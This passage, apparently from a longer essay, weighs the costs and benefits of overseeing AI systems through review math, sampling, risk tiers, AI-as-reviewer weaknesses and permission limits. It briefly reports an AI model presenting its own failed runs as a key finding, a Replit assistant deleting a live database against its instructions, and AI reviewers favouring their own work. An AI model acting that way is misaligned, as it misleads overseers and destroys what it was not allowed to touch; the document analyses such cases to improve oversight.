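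Under the White House Accord, AI companies hire their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did. The government could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning the auditors itself, paying them from a fund that all the companies contribute to, and having a second team repeat some of their tests.

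## How much oversight is worth its cost?

Inspections, audits and the hours staff spend checking an AI system all cost money, and some checks cost more than the errors they prevent. A simple calculation can identify these checks, although it fails for the worst kinds of harm. The calculation also helps explain why many software projects now use AI systems to check other AI systems, and when changing a system is better than watching it more closely.

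### The objections at their strongest

Reviewing an AI system's work can use up the time an organization hoped to save by using it. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI and graded the results by the standard they expect of employees. The two best models met 65% of the criteria on average, so a person still had to find and fix each mistake. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A reviewer could catch this only by examining how the experiment worked, which might take almost as long as repeating it.

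The person who saves time by using AI may not be the one who has to check the result. When someone sends AI-written code to a volunteer project, its maintainers have to check it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and others' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

Oversight can also produce paperwork instead of safety. Ontario's hospitals reported using surgical checklists almost every time, but deaths did not clearly fall. Where every software change needs a recorded review, teams can comply by typing "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, had to count such comments as human review because they could not reliably separate them from real criticism, and an auditor who counts approvals has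 the same problem.

Oversight costs small organizations the most per system, because much of the cost is the same however many systems they sell. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that the AI Act's requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth €170,000. But a study for the Commission by Renda and colleagues estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000. At the upper figure, a company that sells 100 high-risk AI systems would pay €3,300 for each, while one that sells two would pay €165,000 for each, nearly the price of the product. The Act allows small companies simpler documentation and lower maximum fines. It can't exempt them altogether, because a small company's dosing system can poison a patient as easily as a large one's. Sharing the work, for instance through a monitoring service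 that many clinics pay for, would reduce the cost to each organization while keeping the same standard of oversight.

The most serious objection to oversight is that it can delay systems that are safer than the people they replace. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND simulated American road deaths under different rules for releasing driverless cars. Allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives in nearly every scenario than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Waymo's figures suggest that a driverless fleet could have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If human drivers cause 100 injury crashes a year on the routes the fleet would serve, each month of delay would mean about seven more.

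This argument requires someone to know that the system is safer, and Waymo could report its 82% only because it had counted crashes over 270 million miles. The argument is strong against long approvals before release but weak against monitoring afterwards, because monitoring doesn't keep a system from its users. A regulator that can quickly detect a fault and stop a system can also accept the risk of letting it start sooner.

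### When a review pays

Reviewing a case pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, *L* is the loss if nobody catches it, and *c* is the cost of the review.

Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to settle small claims. An error costs $500, a reviewer catches 60% of errors, and each review costs $4. If the system is wrong in 2% of claims, a review saves an average of 2% × 60% × $500 = $6, which is more than it costs. If the error rate is 0.5%, a review saves only $1.50, which is less than it costs. The break-even error rate is $4 / (60% × $500), or about 1.3%.

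The result depends heavily on the reviewer's accuracy. The doctors who checked AI-drafted messages caught at most a third of the planted errors. If the insurer's reviewers caught only 30%, a review at the 2% error rate would be worth $3, less than it costs. Reviewers also overturn some correct decisions. Overturning 1% of correct claims, at a cost of $200 each, would add $1.96 to the average cost of a review and cancel nearly all of the $2 gain.

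The insurer can apply the rule without knowing *p* and *d* separately, because their product is the share of reviewed claims in which reviewers find an error. But a low share can mean either that the system makes few errors or that the reviewers miss many of them. The insurer can find out which by planting errors in the claims and checking how many the reviewers catch.

An organization that considers only the average error rate can also miss a better review plan. Suppose 10% of claims involve unusual policies and have an error rate of 11%, while the rest have an error rate of 1%, which gives the same 2% overall. Reviewing 1,000 claims saves $6,000 and costs $4,000, a net gain of $2,000. Reviewing only the 100 unusual ones saves $3,300 and costs $400, a net gain of $2,900.

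### Why some sampling must continue

If the insurer's error rate is 0.5%, it makes sense to stop reviewing every claim. But suppose the insurer then changes its claim form and the error rate rises to 4%. A review is now worth $12, so at 1,000 claims a day the insurer loses a net $8,000 a day by not reviewing them. Nobody at the insurer knows this, because the reviews were its main evidence of the error rate.

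While the error rate was 0.5%, reviewing a random 50 claims a day would cost $125 a day more than it saved, or about $46,000 a year. The reviews would pay for themselves if they revealed one such rise in errors a year just six days before customers' complaints did. The sample has to include the routine claims that staff no longer check, and a larger sample would reveal a rise sooner.

### Where the rule fails

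The rule gives poor guidance about rare catastrophes. Suppose an error would cost $100 million and a review catches 60% of such errors. The review is worth $60 per case if the chance of the error is 1 in a million, but only 60 cents if the chance is 1 in 100 million. To be 95% confident that the chance is below 1 in a million, a company would need about 3 million cases without a disaster, and for 1 in 100 million it would need about 300 million. The decision therefore depends on a probability the company can't measure. A favourable average also doesn't protect a company that one such loss would bankrupt.

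Companies may also ignore harm to other people when they weigh the cost of oversight. If the insurer's customers bear $450 of each $500 error, the insurer loses only $50, and a review at the 2% error rate is worth only 60 cents to it. Stopping the reviews would save the insurer money, but its customers would lose more than it saved. Courts and regulators can make the company bear some of this loss, as the tribunal did in Moffatt's case, but many customers never find out that a decision was wrong.

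For a new system, nobody knows *p* yet. The insurer can review every claim at first and reduce the reviews as evidence accumulates. A $4 review of a $500 risk costs more than it saves when reviewers find errors in fewer than 0.8% of claims. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.8%, the insurer needs about 375 reviews in a row without an error.

The rule also treats each error as separate. If one wrong setting causes a hundred errors, finding the first can prevent the other 99, so the review is worth far more than the rule's estimate.

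### Matching effort to risk

Industries that can't tolerate a disaster begin with how bad a failure could be. Rabanser and colleagues note that US aviation rules aim for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Nobody can test software for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Regulators therefore accept a standard called DO-178C, which sets objectives for how companies develop and check the software. The number of objectives depends on what a failure could do to the aircraft:

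| Worst effect of a failure | Acceptable rate per flight hour | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 71 | 30 |
| Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 69 | 18 |
| Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 5 |
| Slightly more work for the crew | More often | 26 | 2 |
| No effect on safety | No limit | 0 | 0 |

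The standard adds only 9 objectives but 25 independent checks between the third row and the first. The main extra requirement for the most dangerous software is that someone other than the author check the same work. This partly answers the complaint about paperwork, since a second person's test is harder to fake than another form.

A hospital could rate its AI systems in the same way. If an error in an appointment reminder only wastes a patient's morning, the hospital could rely on complaints and occasional sampling. A system that drafts clinical notes would need regular sampling. One that recommends drug doses would need independent tests before launch, a pharmacist's check, and someone able to stop it at any hour.

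The weakness of basing oversight on a risk rating is that the rating may be too low. Boeing rated a fault in the 737 Max's flight-control software as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly correct it. The software contributed to both of the aircraft's fatal crashes. A hospital makes the same assumption if it gives its dosing system a low rating because a pharmacist will check the doses. It would be safer to rate the system as if the pharmacist would miss the system's errors.

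### More work than people can read

AI agents can produce work faster than people can review it. Stewart's upper estimate in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) is that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. If a company's agents make 1,000 code changes a day and each takes ten minutes to review, the company needs about 21 full-time reviewers.

Much of the code that AI agents propose already goes without a recorded human review. Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 changes that AI agents had proposed to popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found no recorded review for 61% of the changes, and only AI had reviewed about another 23%. People took part in reviewing the remaining 16% or so.

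However, these figures may reflect the habits of the projects more than the use of AI. In projects that also had human-written changes in the data, people took part in reviewing 30% of the AI-written changes and 31% of the human-written ones. The main difference was that 26% of their comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, compared with 2% on human-written changes. Some projects have responded with rules. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), these generally allow AI assistance if contributors disclose it, stay involved and answer for the result.

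Sampling scales much better than case-by-case review. A random sample of 200 cases a day measures the error rate about equally well whether a system handles 2,000 cases a day or 2 million. But at the same error rate, the larger system makes a thousand times as many errors each day until the problem is detected, so a very large system justifies a larger sample or a faster way to detect problems.

### AI systems as reviewers

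An AI reviewer can be worth using even if it misses most errors, because it costs little. Suppose one catches 40% of the insurer's errors at ten cents a claim. By the rule, it pays for itself when the error rate is above 0.05%, compared with 1.3% for the human reviewer. If it wrongly flags 2% of correct claims and each costs $4 for a person to check, that adds only about eight cents a claim.

A catch rate of 40% is at the top of the range that *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured for single reviews. The models reviewed 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, which contained 150 planted errors. Single reviews by various models caught between 20% and 40% of the errors on average. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions together caught 43%, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught 57%. The two reviews in the mixed pair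 caught 37% and 43% individually, so they would have caught 64% together if their misses had been unrelated.

Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the second model may have helped because it was stronger rather than because it was different. The experiment was also small, newer models may catch more errors, and Song didn't check by hand whether the software had matched the reviewers' comments to the right errors.

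Adding more AI reviewers helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, their votes carry as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

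independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2 votes. However many similar judges Kohli added, the number could not exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independent judges would have all failed on fewer than one. Many of these questions also divide people, so some of the "errors" are defensible, but Kohli found about the same lack of independence when models chose the better of two answers.

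Votes work well when the reviewers fail on different cases. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), agents looked up hazard codes for chemicals, and voting kept 36 of 37 failures by single agents out of the final answer. But the test covered only seven substances. One model failed on one of them and another on three, and there was a 4 in 7 chance that these failures would not overlap even if the models had no real tendency to fail on different substances.

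AI reviewers may also favour their own work, as language models did in a 2024 study by Panickssery and others that Song cites. A reviewer with this bias could approve its own mistake and reject a person's correction. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and others studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce the bias and sometimes made it worse. A company should therefore not let a model choose between its own work and someone else's.

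Other weaknesses affect how a company should use the reviews:

- AI reviewers often reject correct code, and *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more detailed instructions can make this worse.
- Style can mislead them. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) cites a test in which AI judges' confident errors rose from 1.5% to 7.9% when wrong answers were elaborately written.
- Some take the author's word. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) attributes 6.5% of AI reviewers' misses to trusting a developer's statement without checking the code.
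- People may ignore the results. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites a finding that about 60% to 70% of AI review comments remain unresolved, though this doesn't mean that they were wrong.

A company can make an AI reviewer more independent by controlling what it sees. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that if an agent misunderstands its task, the tests it writes will confirm the misunderstanding. A second agent can pick up the mistake from the first agent's code, reasons or tests, so it should work from the original request instead.

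The evidence should be independent too. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) cites a proof that someone who sees only the reviewers' reports can't tell whether they rest on separate evidence or on copies of the same source. If three AI reviewers consult the same outdated list of suppliers, they will all approve the same wrong bank account. Calling the supplier to confirm the account would be a better check than adding a fourth reviewer that uses the same list.

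### Changing the system instead of watching it

An organization can also reduce the number of errors it has to catch, or the harm they do, most simply by giving an AI agent fewer permissions. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database even though its instructions forbade it. Even an agent that fails to follow its instructions can't delete a database if its account lacks permission and it has no way around that limit. Pan and colleagues advise companies to specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but to restrict its authority as they would an untrusted account's.

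Limits are often cheaper than reviews. If the insurer's limits send 3% of claims to staff at $4 each, they cost an average of 12 cents a claim. But they don't prevent errors within the limits. An agent that may pay up to $500 per claim can make a thousand wrong payments of that size, so the insurer should also limit the daily total.

Making actions reversible reduces the loss from each error. If holding payments for a day lets the insurer recover 90% of the money it would have lost, the loss per error falls from $500 to $50. At the 2% error rate, a review is then worth 60 cents. This works only if somebody notices the error during that day, and some harm, such as a fatal dose or a leaked medical record, can't be reversed at all.

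A simpler system may need less oversight because staff can understand and test it more fully. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will commit another crime, with a formula that used only their age and number of earlier convictions. The formula was right about 67% of the time and COMPAS about 65%. Not every task has a simple substitute, but a company doesn't know whether it needs a complex system until it has tried a simpler one.

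Sometimes the best choice is not to use AI, even when reviewing its work saves money. At a 2% error rate, the insurer spends $4 reviewing each claim and loses an average of $4 to errors that reviewers miss, for a total of $8 before paying for the AI. Suppose a clerk could settle the same claim for $6, with a $500 error in 0.3% of cases. The clerk would be cheaper, at $7.50 a claim including errors. If the AI's error rate fell to 0.5%, its errors would cost only $2.50 a claim without routine review, and the insurer could switch to it and keep checking a small sample.
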